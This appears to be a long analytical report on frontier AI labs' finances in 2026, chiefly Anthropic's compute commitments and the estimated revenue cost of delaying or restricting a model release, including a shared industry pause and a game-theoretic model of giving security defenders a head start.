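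Google plays a similar role for buildings. Developers have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five data centres for Anthropic's use. They will lease the space to Fluidstack, which will supply it to Anthropic. Google has agreed to absorb part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The evidence for this is good, because much of the borrowing was in place before Anthropic's revenue grew about fivefold in five months. But because of that growth, lenders haven't yet seen how these financing arrangements perform in a bad year.

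### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts Anthropic's future cloud purchases at a minimum of $475 billion, or as much as $750 billion in total with chip leases. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX account for $389.9 billion of the cloud figure. Calling $475 billion a minimum is slightly too strong, because the $389.9 billion includes the full $120.5 billion of the SpaceX deals, which Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes as a maximum.

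Other totals were already in circulation. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reported $518 billion a month before the prospectus became public. The October version left the total blank, so readers added up different parts of it. Anthropic added the total in November, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports it as $900.9 billion.

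| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518bn | Almazora | The compute bill in details of the prospectus that emerged in September |
| $542–567bn | Forlini | $417bn of signed deals, plus an estimated $125–150bn of further capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
| $630bn | Tully | Seven cloud and equipment-lease contracts; Anthropic can't cancel 70 per cent of them by value, or $441bn |
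| Up to $750bn | Kahn | Cloud purchases of at least $475bn, plus chip leases |
| About $800bn | Mowshowitz | Compute commitments in the October prospectus, as a round figure |
| $900.9bn | EconoTimes | Purchase and lease obligations in the 10 November amendment, mostly for compute |

Some of the differences can be reconstructed. Kahn's upper figure matches the sum of the $475 billion of cloud purchases, $125.2 billion of rent on five-year chip leases, and the top of the $125–150 billion estimate. Mowshowitz's figure is close to $832 billion, the sum of three amounts that Global Data Center Hub lists: $265.6 billion of minimum purchases at the end of June, $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started, and about $245 billion that Anthropic added afterwards. Strictly, these shouldn't be added, because the measures in the prospectus overlap.

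The $900.9 billion is the best overall total because it is Anthropic's own, but Anthropic may never pay all of it. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) reports that when the total was $895.4 billion, about $213.8 billion was for arrangements that Anthropic could still end or that depended on conditions, such as a partner raising the money to build. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments outside the total.

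The payment timetable matters more for release decisions than the total owed. Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026. It expects to incur $451.6 billion, about half of the total, before the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic's income is much less certain than its bills. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. According to Kahn, its contracts at the end of June guaranteed only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and its payment schedule makes that warning credible. It also says it expects growth to slow.

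Anthropic's customers are free to leave, but so far they have increased their spending. Its net revenue retention was about 900 per cent in September, so existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. That figure comes from an extraordinary boom and is weak evidence of what they would do if a rival had a much better model. Anthropic is trying to reduce the risk of losing them by offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

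*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of $16.96 billion, slightly more than the early press figure. Anthropic attributed the loss to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year contracts, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the reported loss exaggerates the problem. Still, revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to about $1.72.

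Ordering too little compute is therefore expensive too. At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that a lab with too little capacity would lose customers to competitors, while one with too much might not earn enough to pay for it. He said Anthropic planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thought possible. Anthropic made most of its current commitments after he described this seemingly cautious plan. At the end of 2025, it was committed to at least $54.6 billion of purchases and had $50.2 billion of leases that hadn't started.

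Anthropic can easily cover the $70.7 billion due in the next year. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and private placement added $107.3 billion before fees. Together these are more than three times the amount due. If payments after the first year were spread evenly to the end of 2030, they would come to about $117 billion a year. With no further income and no other expenses, Anthropic's money would then last until early 2029.

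A real delay would be far milder, because customers would keep paying for existing models. Anthropic could still pay its bills if it held back one model for a few months. The greater pressure comes from that $117 billion a year, which is about 70 per cent more than Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter and commits the company to growth that it expects its future models to deliver.

### OpenAI and xAI

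OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so there is no comparable list of what it owes. Altman said in November 2025 that it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The second figure covers a shorter period and is a spending target rather than a sum of announced deals, so the difference doesn't amount to a cut of $800 billion. Still, the lower figure suggests that the $1.4 trillion was never a fixed obligation.

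Deals with suppliers have also changed. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the lab installed its systems. In the 2026 funding round Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion instead. James reports in *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027* that OpenAI also committed to 6 gigawatts of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as the lab took delivery and met other targets. This rewards OpenAI directly for using more compute.

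OpenAI's $122 billion round in March valued it at $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference's *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026). OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a listing in June, but Altman said in September that it had delayed its plans. It doesn't yet have to explain a weak quarter to public shareholders, but it also can't raise money from them as Anthropic has. Its planned compute spending for 2026 is about equal to its revenue run rate, so sales leave nothing for staff and other costs. It depends on private investors much more than Anthropic does.

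xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, so it can draw on a company that also sells rocket launches and satellite internet. Anthropic's rent also keeps coming in if Grok, xAI's model, is late. SpaceX's shareholders would bear the loss if both Grok and the rental business failed, and the 90-day exit clause means that the rent isn't as secure as the total suggests. xAI can afford to wait partly because a competitor is selling so much.

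### Labs with another business behind them

Google and Meta can draw on their advertising income. Alphabet's operations produced about $165 billion in cash in 2025, and Meta's about $116 billion.

Cash from operations doesn't cover all of the large technology companies' capital spending. In February 2026 Alphabet forecast capital spending of $175–185 billion for the year, more than its operations had produced in 2025. Meta forecast $115–135 billion. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. Meta has also used a separate vehicle, of the kind Anthropic uses, for a Louisiana data centre it is building with the investment firm Blue Owl.

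Google and Meta can repay lenders from their long-established advertising businesses, whereas Anthropic depends mainly on future sales of AI. Google and Meta therefore have more financial room to delay a model. They may still hurry, because rivals can take their users and shareholders expect the spending to produce results.

Google is also an unusual supplier because it rents compute to Anthropic, owns shares in it, and competes with it for customers. If a delay to Gemini sent customers to Claude, Google would lose some sales but recover part of the money through Anthropic's compute payments and its stake in the company.

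### Do suppliers who invest encourage heavy spending?

An ordinary investor wants a lab to get by on as little compute as it can. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that cost discipline "disappears entirely" when the investor also supplies the lab's compute, because heavy spending brings the supplier revenue and helps to justify a higher valuation in the next funding round.

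A supplier that owns part of a lab gains from selling it unneeded compute whenever the supplier's profit margin is larger than its share of the lab, so Grogan is right about the direction of the incentive for a supplier with a small stake. Amazon's agreement caps its stake in Anthropic at 12 per cent. Suppose Amazon makes 30 cents of profit on each dollar of compute it sells (an invented figure), and Anthropic spends a dollar on compute it doesn't need. Amazon gains 30 cents as the seller and loses at most 12 cents as a shareholder, unless the waste lowers Anthropic's market value by more than a dollar.

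It is harder to show that suppliers have made labs wasteful. Anthropic's compute costs fell from 160 per cent of revenue in 2025 to 55 per cent in the first half of 2026, while suppliers were increasing their support, then rose to 58 per cent in the third quarter. Fast-growing sales explain much of the improvement, so the ratio doesn't prove that Anthropic was careful. But in March 2026 Grogan expected the structure behind these valuations to collapse, and Anthropic's revenue growth since then is strong evidence against that prediction.

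Anthropic's purchasing doesn't look like that of a captive customer either. It uses four families of chips, has built software to move work between them, and rents from SpaceX, a direct rival. It is also arranging its own dedicated data centres to reduce its dependence on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which have invested in it. Its third quarter was expensive because it had ordered too little long-term compute, the opposite of what we would expect if Grogan were right. Google and Meta spend just as heavily without any supplier as a major shareholder, so competition and the hope of better models may be enough to explain the spending.

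A more direct test would compare what Anthropic pays its investors for chips with what it pays other suppliers for similar ones. Anthropic blacked out the prices in the contracts it published, so outsiders can't make the comparison.

Guarantees give suppliers a reason for restraint that ordinary sales don't. *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips* (Campbell and Pau) calls the first Broadcom deal a risky way to increase demand. Analysts at the bank Mizuho expected Broadcom to earn $63 billion in revenue from Anthropic over 2026 and 2027, against a maximum loss of $29 billion on that first guarantee. Broadcom's profit on the sales will be well below $63 billion, and it has since taken on the second guarantee and the $42 billion loan. *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself warns the loan creates potential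 conflicts of interest. Broadcom therefore has good reason to care whether Anthropic can pay, though it would rather see Anthropic earn more than order fewer chips.

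## What it costs a lab to delay a release

Anthropic owes its suppliers the same rent whether it releases a model in March or in June, but a delay reduces the income that has to cover it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines a company facing such a delay, where customers expect delivery, the safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief sees "a hole opening in the quarter".

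The cost has several parts, and some of them arrive long after the delay is over.

| Part of the cost | When the lab feels it | What makes it larger |
|---|---|---|
| Sales the new model would have made | From the planned launch date | A model much better than the ones the lab already sells |
| Customers who move to rivals | During the delay and for some weeks afterwards | Buyers who can switch easily, and frequent launches by rivals |
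| Compute bills that continue | Every month, with or without a delay | Take-or-pay contracts, which stop the lab from cutting costs when sales fall |
| A worse price for new shares | At the next funding round | A round planned for soon after the launch |
| Less money for the next model | A year or more later | Little cash in reserve |

Adding up the table's rows would count some money twice. A customer lost to a rival also means a lost sale of the new model, and the next model's budget shrinks only because of losses in other rows. Sales and market share are the easiest to measure, because one marketplace publishes weekly figures for almost every model it sells.

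### How quickly a model loses its market

OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers a single connection to hundreds of models and lets them name a fallback in case their first choice fails (Fradkin, 2025, *Demand for LLMs*). A developer can switch models by changing a name in the code.

In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) used OpenRouter's figures to measure how fast a model loses its earning power. They rebuilt weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026, mostly from archived copies of the site's public rankings, and matched each model to its price and its scores on independent tests. They treated every version of a model as a separate product. A version's abilities are fixed at release, so if it loses customers later, the cause is usually something else on the market.

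The main result covers 62 frontier versions, each in the top tenth for capability at launch. The researchers measured from four weeks after launch, because developers need time to build a new model into their products. The median version lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue within the next twelve weeks, and three quarters within twenty weeks. After a year it had lost 96 per cent.

They also estimated an average rate of decline of 0.070 log points a week, or about 7 per cent. *Log points* measure growth and decline, and can be added up over time. A fall of *x* log points leaves a fraction e<sup>−x</sup> of the original amount, so a fall of 0.69 log points halves it.

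OpenAI's GPT-4o followed the common pattern. Its share of revenue climbed to 18 per cent, then fell in steps as rivals released new models, and was below 1 per cent a year after launch. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, had more than 80 per cent of revenue in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks when Anthropic released its successor, although rivals launched comparable models in the same weeks.

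The cost of delay depends heavily on who takes the lost share. If a lab's own next model takes it, the lab keeps the customer. Zhang and colleagues attribute about four fifths of the loss to newer versions from rivals and almost none to price cuts. The lab's own newer versions account for 10 to 14 per cent, or about a third if customers prefer to stay with a developer they already use. The losses attributed to rivals' versions and the lab's own can add up to more than the total, because an older version may gain share in other ways at the same time.

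The evidence that rivals' launches cause the decline is weaker than the evidence for the decline itself. The effect of these launches is hard to isolate because a leading version faces a comparable one more than once a fortnight, which leaves few quiet weeks for comparison. Shares fell by 0.26 log points on average in the four weeks after such a launch, and by 0.24 in the few periods without one nearby.

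Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at which products gained. They assumed that versions more than 26 weeks old, with unchanged prices, were no longer becoming more or less attractive in themselves. Any fall in those versions' combined share then had to be caused by other products, and they could trace which ones. With cut-offs between 12 and 45 weeks, rivals account for 76 to 90 per cent of the loss. The figure drops to 53 per cent with a cut-off of a year, which leaves few old versions to use, and to about two thirds under a different definition of a frontier version. Four fifths is a reasonable central estimate, and the evidence that rivals take most of the lost share is good.

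Because comparable launches are so frequent, a lab will rarely have one date it must beat. If it rushes to release before one rival, another will probably launch within two weeks. The lab should lose a similar share of the market for each week it waits, unless one of those launches is far better than the rest.

### Why the share falls

Zhang and colleagues explain the decline with a short formula:

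rate of decline = buyers' sensitivity to capability × growth in rivals' capability

They measure capability in standard deviations, based on how much the models on sale differ from one another. They estimate a sensitivity of 2.74, so a model one standard deviation better than another, and otherwise identical, gets about fifteen times the market share. The frontier advanced by about 1.03 standard deviations a year. Multiplying these two numbers, with a small correction for the version's own market share, gives a decline of 2.78 log points a year. The separate count of who gained customers, which uses neither number, gives 2.56.

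The formula also works well, on average, when Zhang and colleagues apply it separately to twelve uses of AI, such as programming, finance and role-play. It fails for translation, where it predicts a steady decline that does not appear in the data. A frontier version's share of programming work falls by 0.081 log points a week, while its share of role-play falls by only 0.024. A lab that sells mainly to programmers, as Anthropic largely does, should therefore expect to lose more by delaying a release than a lab whose users want a companion.

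A finished model loses value while it sits unreleased, because its value depends on how it compares with whatever else customers can buy when it comes out.

OpenRouter's customers are unusually quick to leave, and many use several models at once, which limits how far these rates apply elsewhere. The marketplace also excludes large companies with negotiated contracts and the labs' own applications. It was small until recently. By Fradkin's figures, its revenue was a little over $200,000 a day in April 2025, or about $73 million a year, while OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $10 billion that June. OpenRouter's weekly volume grew from 12 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in early 2024 to 164 trillion by October 2026.

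A bank that has spent months checking a model before connecting it to its systems will probably not replace it within twelve weeks. A ChatGPT subscriber may move to a new version overnight when OpenAI changes the default, but OpenAI keeps the subscription. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to switch more slowly than their figures suggest and very heavy users to switch faster. For a whole lab, the OpenRouter switching rates are probably closer to an upper limit than to an average.

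### A twelve-week delay, worked through

Zhang and colleagues don't estimate the cost of delaying a launch, so the following calculation is an inference from their results.

Suppose a lab finishes a frontier model and holds it for twelve weeks, and its later models slip by twelve weeks too. Rivals cause about four fifths (0.056) of the weekly decline of 0.070 log points in a model's share. Most of the rest comes from the lab's own later models, which are also delayed, so only the rivals' part is counted here. Over twelve weeks that comes to 12 × 0.056 = 0.672 log points, so the model starts with e<sup>−0.672</sup>, or about 51 per cent, of the share it would have had.

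Market growth can offset much of the revenue a lab loses when its market share halves. On OpenRouter, revenue grew by about 2.5 log points, or roughly twelvefold, over a typical frontier version's first year. At that pace the market would be 78 per cent larger after twelve weeks, so half the original share would bring in about 89 per cent of the original revenue. Slower growth would offset less of the loss.

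| Market growth per year | Where that rate comes from | Market after 12 weeks | Model's starting revenue, compared with an on-time launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | For comparison | unchanged | 49% lower |
| 1.1 log points (threefold) | OpenAI's total revenue | 29% larger | 34% lower |
| 1.5 log points (4.5-fold) | Anthropic's total revenue | 41% larger | 28% lower |
| 2.5 log points (twelvefold) | OpenRouter's paid revenue | 78% larger | 9% lower |

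Zhang and colleagues think the relevant growth rate is probably lower than OpenRouter's. That favours the middle rows, where the late model starts with about a third less revenue. Growth may also be slowing, which would move the true figure towards the top of the table.

The lab also goes without the model's sales for twelve weeks. Those lost sales and the lower starting revenue are two measures of the same loss, so adding them would count it twice. An on-time model would have lost share to the same rivals by week twelve, so the late model starts out selling roughly what the on-time model would have been selling by then. The lab can measure the loss by the calendar, as about twelve weeks of sales and little after that, or over the model's whole life, as lower sales throughout a life of the same length.

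Both methods give a similar sum. A hypothetical model might bring in money at a rate of $10 billion a year once customers had adopted it. By Zhang and colleagues' estimates, it would earn about $4 billion over its life in a market that wasn't growing, $6.5 billion with growth of 1.5 log points, and $12 billion with growth like OpenRouter's. Losses of 49, 28 and 9 per cent of those totals come to about $2 billion, $1.8 billion and $1.1 billion. Counting the first twelve weeks of sales instead gives a loss of between $1.6 billion and $2 billion. Fast growth makes the percentage loss much smaller but the total larger, so the loss in dollars varies less than the percentages do.

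The share a lab loses by delaying a release also depends on what customers use the model for. If rivals cause four fifths of the decline in every use, a model held for twelve weeks would start with about 46 per cent of its potential share of programming work and 79 per cent of its potential share of role-play.

### What the loss would buy

Those figures are for a single model and overstate what the whole lab would lose, because some customers who would have bought the new model keep paying for one of the lab's older models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a lab with 27 per cent of the market would lose share at 2.07 log points a year if it stopped releasing models. After twelve weeks its share would be 38 per cent lower, and its average share over those weeks would be about 20 per cent lower.

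Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 works out to $15.7 billion over twelve weeks. If all its customers were as mobile as OpenRouter's, a twelve-week delay would cost it about $3.2 billion in sales in a flat market, or $4 billion if the market was growing by 1.5 log points a year. Customers need time to move, so part of the loss would come after the new model was out. (When the alternatives change, developers on OpenRouter take about five and a half weeks to make half of the adjustment.)

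Lost sales reduce the money available for research by a smaller amount, because some of Anthropic's revenue goes to the compute that serves its customers. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.28 billion, so each dollar of sales cost about 15 cents to serve. Each dollar of lost sales therefore leaves about 85 cents less for everything else. Under a take-or-pay contract, Anthropic would still pay the other 15 cents, but its researchers could use the idle chips.

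On that basis, $3.2 billion of lost sales means about $2.7 billion less for other purposes. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research compute in the same six months, so $2.7 billion would pay for about seven weeks of research compute at that rate. EconoTimes reported a lower total for compute, which would leave about $6.5 billion for research, and at that rate $2.7 billion would pay for about eleven weeks.

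That is a serious loss for a research team, but it is only about 1 per cent of Anthropic's cash, so the company could pay for the missing seven weeks of research out of savings. It had $131.9 billion at the end of September, and in November it raised another $81.3 billion from its public listing and $26 billion from a private placement, before fees.

The delay would make Anthropic's quarterly results look much worse than its bank balance. By Tully's account, the company had about $3.45 billion left in the first half of the year after running costs and capital spending, and the delay would use up most of that. The third-quarter operating loss would have been more than $3 billion, instead of the $567 million that Rijo reported. Journalists and shareholders pay close attention to such figures. Although Anthropic's revenue was still growing quickly that quarter, the headlines included *Anthropic’s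 growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (ABC News, 2026). A manager could reasonably dread those headlines even without worrying that the company would run out of money.

One event resembles a test of these numbers. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on who has the authority to stop a lab's work, describes how the US government on 12 June 2026 ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the models returned on 1 July. Anthropic was therefore unable to sell its best models for nineteen days, while its rivals could still sell theirs.

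Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled in the quarter when it was ordered to suspend its best models. This suggests a lab can lose its best models for a few weeks without a collapse in sales, but the evidence is weak. Most of the quarter had passed before the order, Anthropic kept selling its other models, and customers may have expected the suspended ones back soon. A withdrawal also differs from a delay because it takes away something customers already use. Weekly sales figures for June and July would be much better evidence than a quarterly total.

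### Running out of money, or falling behind

A lab's managers may fear a delay because the lab could run out of money or fall behind its rivals. For Anthropic at the end of 2026, a delay of a few months raises only the fear of falling behind. Even if it sold nothing for twelve weeks, the lost revenue would equal about 7 per cent of its cash.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI systems to build better AI systems. This warning proves little by itself, but it is consistent with the calculation that most of the loss from a delay comes from customers moving to other labs.

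A year without releases would threaten Anthropic's survival, whereas a twelve-week delay would affect only its results. If its rivals kept releasing models, Anthropic's market share would fall by 87 per cent over the year, at the rate of 2.07 log points a year. In a flat market it would lose about $39 billion of sales during that year, which it could afford. But it would finish the year with annualised sales of less than $9 billion and compute commitments averaging about $117 billion a year still to come. This calculation gives only a rough idea of scale, because no lab would choose to pause for that long and customers with long contracts would leave more slowly than the formula implies.

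The effect on fundraising depends on when the lab next needs money. Anthropic's implied value fell 4 per cent after the weak third quarter. If the shares in its public listing had sold for 4 per cent less, the listing would have raised about $3.3 billion less, almost the same as the sales lost in a twelve-week delay. A lab that has just raised money can ignore such a fall for a while.

An effect of that size would be hard to detect in the share price. CBS News reports that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and were trading around $95 by the afternoon. A drop of about 15 per cent in a few hours can easily hide the effect of one late model.

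A delay should harm the next model less than the delayed one. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between a version, which loses its value within months, and the knowledge, data and methods that a developer carries into later versions. When a new release put a developer ahead of the other leading labs, its lead in capability shrank by 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year. At that rate, a developer would lose 11 to 15 per cent of its lead in twelve weeks, while the delayed model would lose about half of its market share. This is evidence against the idea that one late launch puts a lab permanently behind, though the lead might shrink faster if the lab were using its best models to speed up research.

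#### A lab with less money

OpenAI is less able than Anthropic to absorb the cost of a delay. The same calculation, applied to its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, gives a loss of about $1.9 billion. That equals about five weeks of its operating losses in 2025, which totalled $20.92 billion according to the accounts that Cape Fear Advisors summarise. OpenAI can survive that as well, but it would have to ask investors for the money.

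A lab that delays a release may also have to wait longer to raise money from the public. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, July 2026) mentioned a report that OpenAI had put off its listing until 2027. A delayed model might make the next private round harder, or have no effect if investors believed that a much better model was nearly ready.

For a small lab, the main danger of a delay is that ordinary expenses will use up its cash. Suppose a hypothetical lab has $6 billion in cash, sales of $500 million a month and costs of $1 billion a month. It plans to release a new model after six months and use the launch to raise money. If the launch is on time, the lab will have $3 billion left when it goes to investors, enough for another six months at the same rate. If the launch is twelve weeks late, it will have about $1.6 billion, enough for just over three months.

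Lost sales account for only about $300 million of the difference. The lab would have spent the other $1.4 billion anyway, but it has spent it before meeting investors rather than after. The investors know the lab needs a deal quickly and can demand a lower price. This lab has reason to fear insolvency because it tied its next funding round to a launch. It could remove much of the pressure by raising money earlier, or by budgeting for a long delay, as Sharma recommends.

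Labs inside Google and Meta can fall behind but are in little danger of insolvency. If they rush releases as much as other labs do, a shortage of cash can't be the main reason for the rush.

### When every lab waits

The calculations so far assume that one lab waits while the others continue. Most of the cost of waiting comes from the others' progress, so it falls sharply if they wait too. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if every company selling proprietary models (ones that customers can use but not download) stopped improving them, each would lose share at 0.53 log points a year instead of 2.07. They would lose it to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

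The table applies both rates to a lab with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, in a market that isn't growing. The annual rates come from Zhang and colleagues, and the rest is inferred.

| | One lab waits alone | All proprietary labs wait |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in share after 12 weeks | 38% | 12% |
| Sales lost over those 12 weeks | $3.2bn | $0.9bn |
| Equivalent in research compute | about 7 weeks | about 2 weeks |
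| Fall in share after a year | 87% | 41% |
| Sales lost over that year | $39bn | $15bn |

A shared delay of twelve weeks costs the lab less than a third as much as waiting alone. It also leaves the proprietary labs in the same order, so investors would have little reason to move their money from one to another, and a lab's salespeople wouldn't have to explain why a competitor's model was better.

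The comparison leaves out market growth. If only one lab waits, new models from the others keep attracting customers to AI, and the lab can sell to some of them later, but those customers may not arrive if every lab waits. Assuming the market would normally grow by 1.5 log points a year, a shared twelve-week delay would cost the lab about $1.2 billion if that growth continued. If growth stopped completely, the lab would lose about $4 billion, the same as if it had waited alone.

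Growth would probably not stop completely in twelve weeks, because a good deal of it comes from the many businesses still working out how to use the models they already have. After a year's pause, though, more of the remaining customers would be waiting for something better. The estimate for a shared delay is therefore more believable for a few months than for a year, and it is a better guide to sales lost to rivals than to total sales.

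How much share a lab loses by delaying also depends on who else takes part. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 0.53 assumes that open-weight models keep improving at the speed of the frontier. If the developers of those models joined the delay, no lab would lose share. Otherwise, every proprietary lab would slowly lose customers to open-weight models, and the pressure to resume would grow as the gap in quality closed.

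Anthropic's stated position is consistent with these incentives. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company would slow the frontier only as part of an industry-wide effort. By these estimates, it could easily afford to wait twelve weeks alone, so lack of money doesn't justify that position, at least for a short delay. But it would lose customers to labs that hadn't waited. A shared delay would be cheap, but hard to arrange without a way to enforce it, because each lab would gain by launching while the others waited.

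## When the same finances favour waiting or a restricted release

A lab loses sales by holding back a finished model only if it has the chips to serve the customers. When every chip is in use, a new model can earn money only by taking compute from an older one.

Suppose a new model needs four times as much compute per answer as the lab's current one, but most customers would pay only twice as much for it. Each chip the lab moves to the new model earns half as much as before. The lab would earn more by selling the new model only to the few customers who will pay more than four times the old price, and waiting for more chips before offering it to everyone else. If the lab has idle chips, though, it should launch widely, because almost any sale adds to its income.

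Labs run short of chips, which is why Anthropic rented so much compute at short notice in the third quarter of 2026. A shortage only gives a lab reason to charge more or limit each customer's use, so it doesn't explain why a lab would check who its customers are and what they plan to do with the model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who used it to find and fix security flaws as part of a programme called Project Glasswing. The system card, the safety report that accompanied the model, gives its "large increase in capabilities" as the reason for not selling it to everyone. The fully restricted phase ended on 9 June. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that Anthropic then released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to the vetted partners.

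The partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, according to claudefa.st, an unofficial website. Fable 5 costs $10 and $50, according to *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026). *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that this is twice the price of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous flagship. The preview therefore cost about five times as much as Opus 4.8.

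Even so, the partners would have had to buy 40 per cent as much as the general public would have for the restricted release to earn as much as a public one at Fable 5's price. A few dozen organisations probably didn't buy that much, so the higher price made up for only part of the lost sales, unless Anthropic lacked the chips to serve the public anyway.

Anthropic may well have lacked the chips. AI chips became more expensive to rent in early 2026, and in May, a few weeks before Fable 5 went on sale, SpaceX disclosed its deal to rent compute to Anthropic. For April and May, a compute shortage fits the facts about as well as the safety reason Anthropic gave.

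Anthropic's releases since June are good evidence that safety is a real reason for its restriction on Mythos, because a compute shortage can't explain them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, except that Fable 5 has restrictions, including refusing requests about security, biology and chemistry. They should need about the same compute to run, yet Anthropic sells Fable 5 to anybody and Mythos 5 only to organisations it has vetted. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the company kept the same limit on Mythos 5.1.

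Anthropic's finances didn't visibly suffer. Its revenue grew by more than 140 per cent in the second quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The public could buy Fable 5 for only about three days of that quarter before the US government's suspension order of 12 June. Investors put $65 billion into the company in May, while Mythos Preview was still restricted. Anthropic didn't need a public launch to grow or raise money, though it might have grown faster with one.

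Anthropic could afford to restrict Mythos Preview partly because customers without access to it still got better models. Anthropic's best public model was Opus 4.6 when it announced Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 by the time Fable 5 came out.

### A head start for defenders

Glasswing gave people who repair software a better model than attackers had. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when a lab should give defenders this advantage and for how long.

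The game has a lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first and decides how many weeks to keep a new model from the attacker. The defender and the attacker then race over the same software flaws, and each can attempt one step a week:

1. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then take about nine weeks to install it.
2. The attacker has to find the flaw and build a way to exploit it. Once a patch is out, the attacker can skip the search and work backwards from the patch.
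3. Each player's chance of completing most of these steps in a given week depends on which model that player has.
4. Every week in which the attacker uses a working exploit, it does damage in proportion to the share of users who haven't installed the patch.

The lab's payoff is:

payoff = defender's welfare − (weekly cost of delay × weeks withheld from the attacker)

The defender's welfare is mainly the damage from attacks, counted as a negative number. One unit is the damage from a week-long attack on an unpatched flaw.

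Giving everyone a better model at once barely helps the defender. When both sides moved from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became about a quarter more frequent and the defender's losses fell only from 13.8 to 13.2 units. The defender works faster with a better model, but the attacker has fewer steps to complete and users install patches no faster. Losses fell to 9.5 units when the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had only Opus 4.6, an advantage the defender doesn't get if the model is withheld from both sides.

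For Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best head start is 24 weeks if the two sides are racing over two flaws, and typically about 12 weeks if there is only one. When they varied the uncertain success rates at random, some head start beat immediate public release in 80 to 95 per cent of trials, depending on which new model the lab was releasing. The rates are less reliable than this makes them sound, because GPT-5.1 estimated them from test results while simulating five security experts.

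The cost of delay is even less certain, because Landolt and colleagues had no data on it and chose a value of 0.05 units a week. In their results, the 24-week head start improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 units, so it beats immediate release as long as each week of delay costs the lab less than 3.48 ÷ 24, or about 0.145 units.

That limit can be converted into dollars. If Anthropic stopped releasing models and lost customers at the rate Zhang and colleagues estimate, it would lose about $11 billion of sales in 24 weeks, or roughly $470 million a week. A week's attack on an unpatched flaw would have to do more than $3 billion of damage for the head start to be worthwhile. Few flaws are that serious, though the threshold is much lower for a lab that keeps releasing other models, as Anthropic did.

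The formula also assumes that the lab cares about the defender's losses as much as its own. A lab that counted only its own money would release the model immediately, since waiting would only cost it money. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a lab weighing its private cost of delay may choose too short a head start. Their game also leaves out rival labs. If a competitor released an equally capable model in week five, the attacker would have it too, and the first lab would gain little from waiting longer.

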